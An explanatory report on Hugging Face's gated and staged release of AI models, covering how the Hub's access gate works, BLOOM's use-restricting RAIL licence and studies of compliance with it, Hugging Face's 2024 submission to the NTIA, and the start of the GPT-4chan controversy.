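# Hugging Face on gated and staged release of AI models

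## Gated and staged release, and how the Hub's access gate works

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run or alter the model without its developer's involvement. A model whose weights the public can download is called an open-weight model. A developer can instead offer API access, which lets users send requests to servers run by the developer or another host and receive the model's output without getting the weights.

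How a developer releases a model matters so much because a download can't be taken back. While a developer hosts a model, it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards or shut the service down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching public access to a model's capabilities, lists roughly these controls and points out that none of them still applies to a downloaded copy. Someone with a copy can train it further for a different purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on, and the developer may never know.

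Removing a model's files from a hosting site after release helps a little. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removal is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, who then struggle to find a copy. It doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. A developer who fixes a flaw in an open-weight model also cannot make anyone install the fixed version.

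Hugging Face, a company with a sale to Nvidia pending in December 2026, runs the Hub, a site where developers post models, datasets and small applications. The Hub hosts a large share of the world's open-weight models. In mid-2026 Hugging Face reported totals of over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. A year earlier, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an outside study, counted 1.86 million models, which made the Hub the largest public repository of its kind. Most of the models get little use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used the Hub's full download logs and found that only 851,000 models had reached 200 downloads by August 2025, and that these accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

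### Between closed and open

Developers can choose a middle ground between keeping a model's weights private and posting them for everyone. In a staged release, they open access gradually, pausing to look for misuse and study possible harms. In a gated release, they narrow the audience by requiring people to apply for access. The two are often combined, since the first stage of a staged release tends to be gated and limited to a small group.

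*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out a widely used ordering of release options. Irene Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, sorted generative systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Imagen, Google's image generator |
| Gradual or staged | More at each stage | GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model |
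| Hosted | A page or chat bot for typing inputs and seeing outputs | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud-based or API | Queries from their own programs, sometimes further training | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B, Meta's language model |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, the BigScience collaboration's language model |

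The levels classify systems by what outsiders can access, regardless of licence terms, so BLOOM is at the open end even though its licence forbids certain uses. Gating is not a separate level because, in Solaiman's scheme, a developer can gate a hosted model, an API or a download.

Her two examples of staged release turned out differently. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, while researching it with outside partners. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, opening a hosted version before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later. A staged release therefore depends on keeping the files secure until the last stage.

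*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that the debate had focused too narrowly on release, since a model can be available to everyone even when most people can't make practical use of it. The paper split practical access into three parts: resourcing, meaning the hardware and money to run the model; technical usability, meaning whether a person has the skills to use it, or an interface that makes up for lacking them; and utility, meaning whether the model does anything worthwhile for that person, for instance in their own language.

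They give figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model that anyone Meta approved could download for free. Running it locally in a compressed form took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. At the original precision, the processors cost $300,000. Other companies sold API access to the same model for $5 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one). A small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, with 8 billion parameters, could run on a personal computer.

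This implies, although the paper doesn't make it explicit, that the price of hardware keeps far more people from using a very large model than any gate's application form could. The form may be the only obstacle to using a small model.

### The gate, step by step

Hugging Face told the US government in 2024 that gating can widen access while limiting release. It was referring to a feature that any model author on the Hub can turn on. *Gated models*, a page in Hugging Face's official documentation, describes how the feature works.

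1. The author opens the model's settings page and clicks a button to enable access requests. Models have no gate until somebody does this.
2. The user logs in to a Hugging Face account, visits the model's page in a browser and agrees to share a username and email address with the author. Applications are personal, so a company cannot apply once for all its staff.
3. Under automatic approval, which is the default, the user gets the files at once. Under manual approval the request waits on a "pending" list until the author accepts or rejects it.
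4. The user downloads the files. In a browser, being logged in is enough. A script has to supply a token, a string of characters tied to the user's account.
5. The author can withdraw access at any time and without notice, in either mode.

The author can also export a file listing everyone who has requested access, with each person's username, full name and email address, and the time and status of their request.

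Authors can add to the form by writing a few lines of settings into the model's description. In one sample from the documentation, users agree under a custom prompt not to run experiments that harm human subjects. They then enter their company and a date, choose a country and a purpose (research, education or other) from menus, and tick a box promising non-commercial use only. The author receives these self-reported answers along with the user's email address.

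Hugging Face doesn't describe any step for checking these answers. A user can name a company that doesn't exist, or tick the non-commercial box while planning to sell a product. Under automatic approval, the user gets the files without the author having to read the form first. Solaiman and colleagues also note that collecting personal data to decide on permissions raises both privacy concerns and the problem of verification.

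An author who wants real screening has to choose manual approval and review the requests. Hugging Face lets authors use a script to list pending requests and accept or reject them, so the vetting can happen elsewhere. Meta did this for the first release of Llama 2, its 2023 language model, by having users apply on its own website as well as on the Hub. In such a set-up, the author collects Hub usernames on the outside form and a script approves the matching requests. Authors can also use this set-up to require payment for access. Users have to complete both forms correctly. In a forum thread called *Meta LLama2 models*, a user reported a rejection on the Hub after applying there before filling in Meta's form.

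Paying organisations can gate a whole collection at once. Under Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, a single approval gives a user access to every model in the collection, including models the organisation adds later. This reduces paperwork, but it also means an author may have approved someone for a model that did not exist when that person applied, which doesn't fit well with deciding access model by model.

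Authors can use a separate setting to block users in the European Union, meant for models whose licence or terms prohibit distribution there. It works only on models that are already gated, and it determines a user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Users can get around it by routing their connection through a server outside the EU, so the setting probably does more to show that the author tried to honour the licence than to stop determined users.

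Nobody seems to have published a count of gated models on the Hub for 2025 or 2026. The closest figures are download shares from Longpre and colleagues, whose team included Hugging Face staff. They examined the most popular models, which together made up about half of all downloads. Gated models' share of those downloads was nil up to 2022 and about 3.6% in 2025. The share for models that only required users to accept conditions rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.3% in 2024, then fell to 2.4% in 2025. Since Meta's Llama series is gated, a few well-known models may account for much of the total, and the share of all models with a gate could be higher or lower.

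### Leaks and copies

Solaiman defined gating as a selective process in which people block high-risk or out-of-scope uses. The Hub's default setting hardly meets that definition, because it turns away only people who are unwilling to share an email address. It gives authors little control, but it does record who has access. Hugging Face's *Organizations* recommends the feature to organisations that need to track who accesses a model for licensing or privacy reasons. An author can also use the record to tell users about a flaw, or to show that a particular user accepted the terms.

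Manual approval lets a developer choose who gets the files, but not control what those people do with them. In the same 2023 paper, Solaiman called the gating of downloadable systems "unreliable as a technical mechanism". Researchers share their credentials or the weights with colleagues, and the developer cannot see it happen. She still thought a gate was worth having because it makes sharing harder.

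Meta supplied the standard example within weeks. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, and offered the weights to selected researchers. CyberScoop reported that Meta would approve them case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a torrent, a link for peer-to-peer file sharing, on the forum 4chan. That was about a week after Meta began taking requests, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Copies spread quickly, and somebody filed a request on Meta's own code page to have the torrent link added there. Guzman (2023) wrote in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* that anyone could now download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished. Meta said it would keep sharing its research openly.

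That June, US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2023), a Republican and a Democrat who led the subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They asked how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA and what it had done to prevent abuse. According to the account from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), the two judged Meta's vetting to have been minimal. It may have been, but better vetting would have helped less than one might hope, because one leak is enough and the chance of one grows with every approval. If each approved person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 63% for a thousand people and over 99% for five thousand. The one-in-a-thousand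 figure is invented, but at any steady rate above zero, a leak becomes nearly certain as the list gets longer.

If an author rejects a user who has already downloaded the files, the user can't download them again but keeps the copies on their own disk. Solaiman and colleagues point out more generally that nobody can monitor a model running on someone's own machine.

People rarely need a leak to get a gated model, since copies circulate on the Hub itself. Anyone with access to a model can convert or compress it and post the result as a new model, which has no gate by default. Much of this repackaging is ordinary and useful. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in it, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. A compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B was among the ten most downloaded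 recent models that year.

Users openly send each other to such copies. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone had waited a while for access to several Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models and had also tried Meta's website, which returned an error. Another user suggested the ungated versions uploaded by unsloth, a publisher of adapted models, and the first user said they would use those for now. Meta's gate had delayed someone who was willing to follow the rules, and who then got an equivalent model without Meta's approval.

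### Refused or left waiting

Model authors also turn away people who seem to have good reasons to apply, and Hugging Face leaves these decisions to the authors. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, Meta had approved a user's request for Llama 3.3 on its own site but refused the same user access on the Hub. A forum reply said that Hugging Face does not in principle intervene, and that Meta's employees had presumably reached two different results. In *Hugging Face Gated Community*, another user could not find out why Meta had refused a request for Llama 3.2.

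Waiting for access can be as harmful as being refused. In *Reasonable time to wait for access request approval?*, a master's student could not start a final project because requests for gated models and datasets had gone unanswered, and asked whether it was fair to call such work "open access". The student was told that manual review can take from a few hours to more than a week.

In the summer of 2026, at least ten rejected applicants posted appeals on the Hub for access to Meta's SAM 3 or its update SAM 3.1, models that outline and track objects in images and video. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart wanted the model for academic robotics at Harbin Institute of Technology. In *Request to reset rejected SAM 3 access application*, Cymbidiumssp gave Wuhan University as an affiliation and planned to look for waste dumps in aerial and satellite images. In *Request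 to Reconsider Rejected Access for Automotive Wheel Segmentation Research*, VSVedeneev could only guess that the project description had been unclear. In *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, zrcml123 denied having knowingly submitted a full application.

Six of the ten applicants named a Chinese employer or university, or gave China as their country, and the other four gave no location. One of the six, stone0218, promised in *reset of SAM 3.1 access request* to comply with trade controls. The appeals establish that Meta refused people who described civilian work and gave them no explanation. They don't establish why, or whether Meta has a policy on applicants from China, because none of the ten reported a reason from Meta and the harmless purposes are the applicants' own descriptions. They also don't establish how often Meta refuses people, since those it let in had no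 cause to post.

These refusals were worse because they were final. Under the Hub's rules, a rejected user could not apply for the same model again, even to correct a mistake. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001 had put up a public profile and a project page to support a second application, then found that the Hub would not accept one. In *Reapply for database/model access after rejection*, a user blamed an earlier refusal on not having set their academic email address as primary. After the user linked that address, the same administrator approved them for a different model, but the first refusal stood.

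A Stanford laboratory that hosts gated medical models, and requires applicants to have valid ethics training, complained in *Gated Models – Entering & Displaying Rejection Reason?* that it could not use the website to tell applicants which part of the form they had got wrong. Hugging Face's API accepted a short reason, but applicants never saw it on the model's page.

Hugging Face has since added a fourth status, "reset", alongside pending, accepted and rejected, according to the October 2026 text of its *Gated models*. When an author resets a request, the user loses any access they had, receives an email that can include a reason, and can fill in the form again on their next visit. A rejected user still cannot reapply without the author's help, so someone in liangzi001's position would have to ask Meta, as liangzi001 did.

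## BLOOM and the licences that forbid certain uses

A licence can set rules for what people do with a model after they download it, when a gate no longer helps, and those rules can apply to everyone who later receives a copy. In 2022 Hugging Face helped write such a licence for BLOOM, BigScience's language model. By January 2024 developers had put that licence or a similar one on over 40,000 models on the Hub.

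### How BigScience released BLOOM

BigScience began with talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the French public bodies behind Jean Zay, a national supercomputer. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers were concerned that companies were training very large language models privately, with no oversight from other researchers or from the people the models might hurt. They won a grant of computing time, wrote an ethical charter and divided the work among 30 groups. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people registered and that hundreds of them contributed to the project's releases.

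BLOOM has 176 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up its weights), and BigScience trained it on text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. PaddleNLP's copy of the model card gives an estimated release date of 11 July 2022. Anyone could download the weights under a licence that forbade certain uses.

Solaiman used BLOOM as her example of a fully open release, but its training text, a 1.61-terabyte corpus called ROOTS, was harder to get. BigScience offered 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS, about 45%, for direct download. Researchers who needed the whole corpus and had a relevant project were invited to apply through a sign-up form.

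BigScience treated the weights and the corpus differently because it had made the weights and could set its own terms for them, but had gathered the corpus from other people's writing. Le Scao and colleagues explain that it held back parts of the corpus because of licences on the text, privacy risks, and agreements with the organisations that supplied it. For instance, BigScience sought explicit permission from the French newspaper *Le Monde* to use its articles within the project. A list of forbidden uses would not have solved these problems, since publishing someone's private details can harm them before any user breaks a rule.

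### What the licence allows and forbids

Before BLOOM, *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that developers could make responsible use legally enforceable by writing it into their licences. The RAIL Initiative, a group set up in 2019 to promote this approach, helped BigScience draft BLOOM's licence. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) as one that forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the material on to keep the same restrictions.

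BLOOM's licence, dated 19 May 2022, gives everyone a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, sublicense and distribute the model and modified versions (BigScience, 2022). BigScience claims no rights in the text users generate, but holds them accountable for it.

In return, users accept thirteen restrictions, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* reproduces in full. They may not use BLOOM:

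- to break any applicable law
- to exploit or harm minors
- to spread verifiably false information "with the purpose of harming others"
- to spread personal information that can be used to harm someone
- to publish generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it
- to defame or harass people
- to impersonate people
- to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights
- to discriminate against people for their social behaviour or personality
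- to discriminate against people for legally protected characteristics
- to exploit the vulnerabilities of a group in a way likely to cause harm
- "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation"
- to produce information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime

Some of these restrictions depend on the user's purpose or the likely harm, while others close off a whole field. A hospital would breach the medical restriction even if it had carefully tested its BLOOM-based system. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, an announcement of a later version, explains that the restrictions respond either to users' intentions or to the technical limits of models. Technical limits are a reasonable basis for a rule about a model released in 2022, but the rule also covers improved versions that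 may no longer have the same limits. The Initiative says that a user with a harmless case should ask the licensor for an exception.

The restrictions cover derivatives of BLOOM as well as BLOOM itself. A "derivative" includes a fine-tuned version (one that somebody has trained further) and a separate model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly. Offering a model over the internet counts as distribution, even if nobody downloads it. Anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must include the restrictions in their own terms as an enforceable provision, give recipients a copy of the licence and require their own users to comply. They can otherwise set their own terms.

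The licence provides few remedies once someone breaks a restriction. No clause ends the licence for misuse. The only termination clause withdraws the patent rights the licence granted from a user who sues over patents in BLOOM. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", but it has no way of doing so on somebody else's computer. BigCode, a later project organised by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, acknowledged in the FAQ in its *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* that its own models have no built-in mechanism for remote restriction.

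BigScience's remaining option is to go to court. It could argue that it gave permission only on certain conditions, so a user who breaks them is infringing copyright or breaching a contract. The copyright claim would depend on how copyright applies to AI models, which *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) describes as uncertain.

### One chain from BLOOM to an app

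Suppose Firm A fine-tunes BLOOM to answer customers' questions and posts the new version on the Hub. Firm B breaks the licence's medical restriction by using that version in an app that explains blood-test results to patients. One patient follows the app's advice and is harmed as a result.

The licence binds Firm A directly. If Firm A included the thirteen restrictions in its own terms and gave Firm B a copy of BigScience's licence, it has probably done everything the licence clearly requires. Firm A's terms then bind Firm B. Because Firm B offers a derivative to the public, it must also require patients to respect the restrictions, including the one on interpreting medical results, which is the app's purpose.

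Firm A could sue Firm B for breaking their agreement, although it may not want to sue a customer. BigScience might have a copyright claim, but the licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the licensor, so it is unclear who would bring the case and pay for it. The patient has an even weaker case, because the licence doesn't expressly let people harmed by misuse enforce it.

If Firm A forgot to include the restrictions, Firm A is in breach and Firm B may never have agreed to them. BigScience would find it hard to make a contract claim against Firm B, so it would have to rely on copyright.

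In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell worked through a similar chain using the general version of the licence, which has the same wording on these points. In his example, somebody uses a company's modified BigScience model to harass him online. He couldn't tell whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company had to. As he read it, a distributor must make the restrictions enforceable, but the licence doesn't specify by whom and doesn't clearly require anyone to enforce them. He pointed to a case in which the Software Freedom Conservancy, as a buyer of Vizio televisions, was arguing that buyers can enforce an open-source licence themselves. A victim of AI misuse might try something similar, though the Conservancy was seeking source code it believed buyers were owed.

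### The later licences

After BLOOM's release, people kept asking whether they could redistribute it. They could, but the RAIL Initiative decided that the name "RAIL" didn't make this clear, especially as Meta had released OPT-175B under a licence that also forbade certain uses but allowed only research. The Initiative therefore introduced the name OpenRAIL for licences that forbid certain uses but otherwise allow free use, modification and redistribution. On 18 August 2022, BigScience published a version for any model, BigScience OpenRAIL-M (the M stands for "model"). It kept the thirteen restrictions with small changes. For example, BLOOM's licence had forbidden all impersonation, while the new one forbade impersonating people without their consent.

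Stable Diffusion, the image generator, brought these terms to many more users. Its CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence was adapted from BLOOM's. A revised version, listed in ScanCode LicenseDB as the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, followed in November 2022. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that the model's developers later switched to an open-source licence and then went back to a RAIL.

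BigCode wrote its own version of the licence for StarCoder, a model that generates computer code. An interim text added a ban on generating malware and dropped BigScience's requirement that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. The final licence, which the OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* dates to May 2023, also requires people who distribute the model to document it.

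### Objections and replies

These licences do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, which requires that people be free to use software for any purpose. BigCode concedes this in its FAQ but argues that "open" here refers to free access, modification and redistribution, including commercial redistribution, outside the forbidden uses. McDuff and colleagues say they want such clauses to be optional for developers.

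The dispute is partly about who can use the word "open", but it has practical consequences. Licences such as the GNU General Public License (GPL) require people who reuse code to share the result on the same terms. McDuff and colleagues noted in 2024 that a developer whose project includes GPL code may therefore be unable to release it under an OpenRAIL.

Other critics object to particular restrictions. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, posting as yjernite, opened the thread *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher called murawaki objected there to clause (e), which requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text. Murawaki works on linguistic steganography, which hides a secret message inside ordinary-looking text and might one day help people evade censorship. Labelling the text as machine-written would defeat the purpose. A BigScience member thanked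 murawaki and promised to discuss the point with colleagues, but the thread records no decision.

Clause (e) is a problem more because it is broad than because it is vague. It is clear enough that murawaki could see it covered the research, and it makes no exception for uses its drafters might approve of. Asking the licensor for permission could help one researcher with one model, but it would work poorly for a whole field, since each model may have a different licensor. BigCode acknowledges that restrictions can be too generic, or so narrow that they miss harmful uses.

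Licences that forbid certain uses also raise the question of why a model's developers should decide what everybody else may do with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that private parties write use policies unilaterally, that forbidden uses differ widely between developers, and that enforcement lacks transparency. BigCode says that people who build a model should do what they can to prevent harm from it. This is a good reason for having some restrictions, although it doesn't show that a developer has chosen the right ones.

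The RAIL Initiative leaves decisions about enforcement to each licensor. It argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because enforcement is always possible, but it accepts that having the restrictions in the licence may not be enough. Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can deter people who read the terms and have something to lose. He thinks a stronger licence could have made the threat more credible by requiring distributors to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and by letting victims sue. BigScience could have included such terms without changing the list of forbidden uses.

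A licence can give a hosting site grounds to remove a model, and a site can act faster than a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face removed models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence in their public conclusions.

### Who uses the licences, and who keeps to them

The licences spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues examined the 174,163 models on the Hub that had a licence in January 2024. RAILs had grown from 1% of licensed models in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% (41,700 models) a year later. Only Apache licences were more common. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, so many of the most popular models had other licences.

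The team also interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences, and they said they were torn between wanting to share their work openly and worrying about what people would do with it. But the 24% probably overstates how many developers chose these licences deliberately. Image generators were the most common type of model with them, largely because of Stable Diffusion, and anyone who posts a modified version of it has to keep the restrictions.

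The share had fallen by 2025. That year McDuff and colleagues looked at 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. RAILs accounted for 12.1%, even though this included all licences that restrict behaviour, such as Meta's for Llama. Open-source licences accounted for 61.5%. If the percentages refer to licensed models, as they seem to, about 79,000 models were under RAILs, nearly double the number some sixteen months earlier, even though the share had halved. Some developers had also moved away from use restrictions. DeepSeek put them on its V3 model and then released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

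Compliance is harder to measure. In the largest attempt, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from models on the Hub to software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models, then analysed the code to confirm that it ran the model. This left 136,375 repositories (project folders) using 6,999 models. They then extracted each repository's licences and checked them against a set of compatibility rules.

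By their count, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and a repository violated the model's licence. In 85% of these violations, a model with a machine-learning licence (a category that includes OpenRAIL and Llama's licence) was used in software under a permissive licence. Only 0.4% of the links from these models led to software with the same type of licence.

The researchers compared licence labels and did not look for harassment, medical advice or any other forbidden use. The 35.5% figure depends heavily on their rules, under which an application must carry the model's terms. When they instead used a European Commission compatibility table that has no rules for AI licences, the violation rate was 3.2%.

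Some of these links may also not be breaches, because a program can contain an instruction to fetch BLOOM from the Hub without containing BLOOM itself. BigScience's licence requires people who distribute the model or a derivative to pass on its restrictions, but it exempts the accompanying source code. A programmer who shares only code that calls the model may be entitled to release that code under a permissive licence. The study is therefore better evidence that users lose sight of the restrictions than that a third of projects are breaking the law.

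*Don't Trust the Label*, a follow-up by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), found much the same pattern in a different sample. Machine-learning licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Of 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a known licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's type of licence. The sample includes only models whose developers declared their training data, about 7% of those on the Hub, and the researchers don't know which way this skews the result.

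Modified models give a more direct test, because a fine-tuned model is clearly a derivative. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models on the Hub and found that the licence had changed in 15% of them. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences, including several OpenRAILs, towards permissive ones. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) classed 34.8% of the licence patterns they found across families of models as incompatible. In about a fifth of the conflicts, a licence with AI-specific restrictions was replaced by one without them. A changed label isn't always a breach, since a developer may choose another licence and add the restrictions to it, but the next user can't learn of the restrictions from a plain MIT licence.

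None of these studies measures how often people use models in forbidden ways. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking this were "severely lacking" and that courts had not tested the clauses. Software can detect that a program contains a particular model, but it's much harder to detect that somebody is using the model to deceive people.

### Combining a licence with a gate

Jewitt and colleagues advise developers who need compliance to back up their licence with a contract or gated access. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one such arrangement. The model's developers released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and put the acceptable-use rules in a separate policy. Users have to accept the policy at the Hub's gate, which records their agreement. This gives the developers better evidence against someone who downloads the model from the Hub than a licence file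 alone would. But Apache 2.0 lets that person share the model, and whoever receives the copy hasn't agreed to the policy.

The licence also matters under the EU's AI Act, which excuses providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences limited to research or non-commercial use from this exemption. A model can still qualify with specific, proportionate restrictions on grounds of safety or fundamental rights, and with reasonable checks on who users are, provided these don't discriminate unfairly. BLOOM's list of forbidden uses would be harder to fit within these terms than a narrow ban on, say, weapons development, because it rules out all medical advice and all undisclosed machine-written text, however harmless.

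## What Hugging Face told the US government in 2024

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" (general-purpose models that could also do serious harm) with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, handled this work. It published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February 2024 and gave people until 27 March to reply.

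NTIA already knew some of Hugging Face's ideas. Its notice cited Solaiman's paper on levels of release and a company blog post about OpenRAIL licences. It also listed benefits that Hugging Face was likely to stress, such as competition, cheaper access for universities and small businesses, and closer outside scrutiny. Hugging Face sent a 20-page response.

### The argument for openness

Hugging Face asked NTIA to look beyond weights and consider at least three components: the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. A model's biases and risks come partly from its training data and from how people deploy it, so someone who has only the weights can't fully explain its behaviour. Weights still mattered a great deal, because training had become so expensive that most researchers could study large models only if someone else had built them.

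The company then distinguished breadth of access from scale. Scale is how many people can use a model, and breadth is how varied they are, especially whether they include independent outsiders well placed to find its faults. For example, giving a model's files to 200 auditors, doctors and linguists in 40 countries would provide more breadth, at a much smaller scale, than a chatbot that ten million people can question but not inspect. Hugging Face told NTIA that gating can provide breadth without scale, and cited the form through which researchers applied for BigScience's training corpus.

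That form fits the description better than the Hub's own gate does. Hugging Face described "an (independent) organization" granting access for specific, well-motivated projects. On the Hub, the model's author decides who gets access, and can use manual approval to choose a small, varied group or to keep critics out.

Hugging Face also objected to treating APIs as the safe alternative. A hosted model can reach far more people than a download, including malicious users who lack the hardware to run it. Hosts can block abusers, but the blocks are easy to get around and sometimes stop honest researchers. Hosts may also store users' private data. A company that has built a model into a popular product may be reluctant to switch it off when something goes wrong.

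For misuse by hostile actors, the company named three conditions under which open weights can be riskier than an API:

- the attacker needs to fine-tune the model in a way the API doesn't allow
- software can easily recognise the malicious output
- the API's safeguards hold up against simple evasion

The second and third conditions matter because a host that can't recognise misuse, or can't stop it, offers little more protection than a download. Malicious code, for instance, can look much like legitimate code. But the argument then depends on hosts' safeguards being weak. Each improvement in them makes an API safer relative to a download and strengthens the case for withholding some weights.

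When asked which risks were the most severe and the most likely, Hugging Face chose non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures and videos made of real people without their consent. One reason was that openness makes a particular difference to this harm, a significant concession from a company that hosts open models. It added that the most worrying models fall well below the proposed "dual use" thresholds, and that a group with moderate resources could train one from scratch. It concluded that policy should target uses and apply to models however people access them.

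A rule for only the largest models would indeed miss this harm. That is a good reason not to rely on such a rule alone, but it doesn't show that releasing the largest models is safe. A government could have one rule for intimate imagery and another for models that help with cyberattacks.

The company's case for outside evaluation is stronger. Researchers need to run a model on hardware they control to measure its energy use, and they need more than an API usually provides to check what it has memorised or whether training on test questions has inflated its scores. Developing new tests takes many attempts, which cost less on a local copy. API providers can also change the model without notice, so a result from one month may not hold the next. Developers run their own tests, but they have commercial reasons to play down problems.

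All of this supports giving the weights to evaluators, but not necessarily to everyone. Gated release could do that if whoever controlled access were willing to admit critics. Hugging Face answered that auditing works best when auditors don't need the developer's cooperation, which open weights can help make possible. An independent gatekeeper could also help, but the company acknowledged that calls for collective boards to make release decisions had gone unanswered.

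### Where it accepted limits, and what it asked for

Hugging Face accepted that some models need restrictions. It told NTIA that models trained specifically on personal data, malware or hate speech may have different release conditions, and that in high-risk settings "existing controls on information flow should apply". It also favoured limiting access to datasets of harmful material, since people need such data to fine-tune a model for harm.

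Hugging Face mentioned gating when asked about storing weights securely. The strictest option it described was a trusted research environment, in which researchers work with a model inside an isolated virtual machine. This takes a lot of computing power and staff time. The company offered gated repositories as a convenient way to balance "easy access for legitimate researchers" against limited release, and noted that researchers may sign agreements not to pass the weights on. Gating gives less protection than a trusted environment, because users who are granted access can take the files away.

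From the government, Hugging Face wanted more documentation and more money for evaluation. It asked for:

- a voluntary reporting framework, in which developers disclose which repeatable evaluations they have run
- significantly more investment in evaluation, with a well-funded role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency
- computing power and access to models for public-interest researchers
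- inventories of the AI models inside a product, like the lists of components that software suppliers provide
- firm transparency requirements for all commercial products

Hugging Face opposed any single cutoff, including the executive order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training. It argued that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that developers will adapt to any cutoff the government sets. It said requirements should depend on the use and on whether the setting is research or commercial. It also said models that rely on very large cloud capacity, because of their size or their number of users, should get extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits.

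These proposals would have suited Hugging Face, because the extra scrutiny would have fallen mostly on companies running big hosted services. A site sharing research models would have faced little beyond the documentation it already encouraged. The proposals could still be right, but NTIA had reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

The company also described its own rules. It required documentation for anything on the Hub with over 10,000 downloads, and its content guidelines covered breaches of consent and models used for intentional harm. Moderators considered how a developer had built and documented a model, as well as the model's test results. The company cited one decision about the model GPT-4chan and another about the model StarPII.

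### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan. He fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan where racist and antisemitic posts are common. His bots then wrote more than 30,000 posts on the board over a few days, posing as people. He published a video about it on 3 June 2022, and he also put the model on the Hub for anyone to download.

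According to The Gradient (2022), Kilcher had approached Hugging Face before the release. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, wrote on 8 June that the gate "was just not ready at the time" and that the company probably should have asked Kilcher to wait.

The argument took place on the model's page, in *Decision to Post*, a thread opened by KCramer. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, proposed copying the way medical researchers share sensitive data, in which applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before getting the files. Kilcher asked for a concrete harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words. They were arguing about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. The Gradient replied that he had made abuse easier, because anyone wanting a hate-speech bot could now skip the training.

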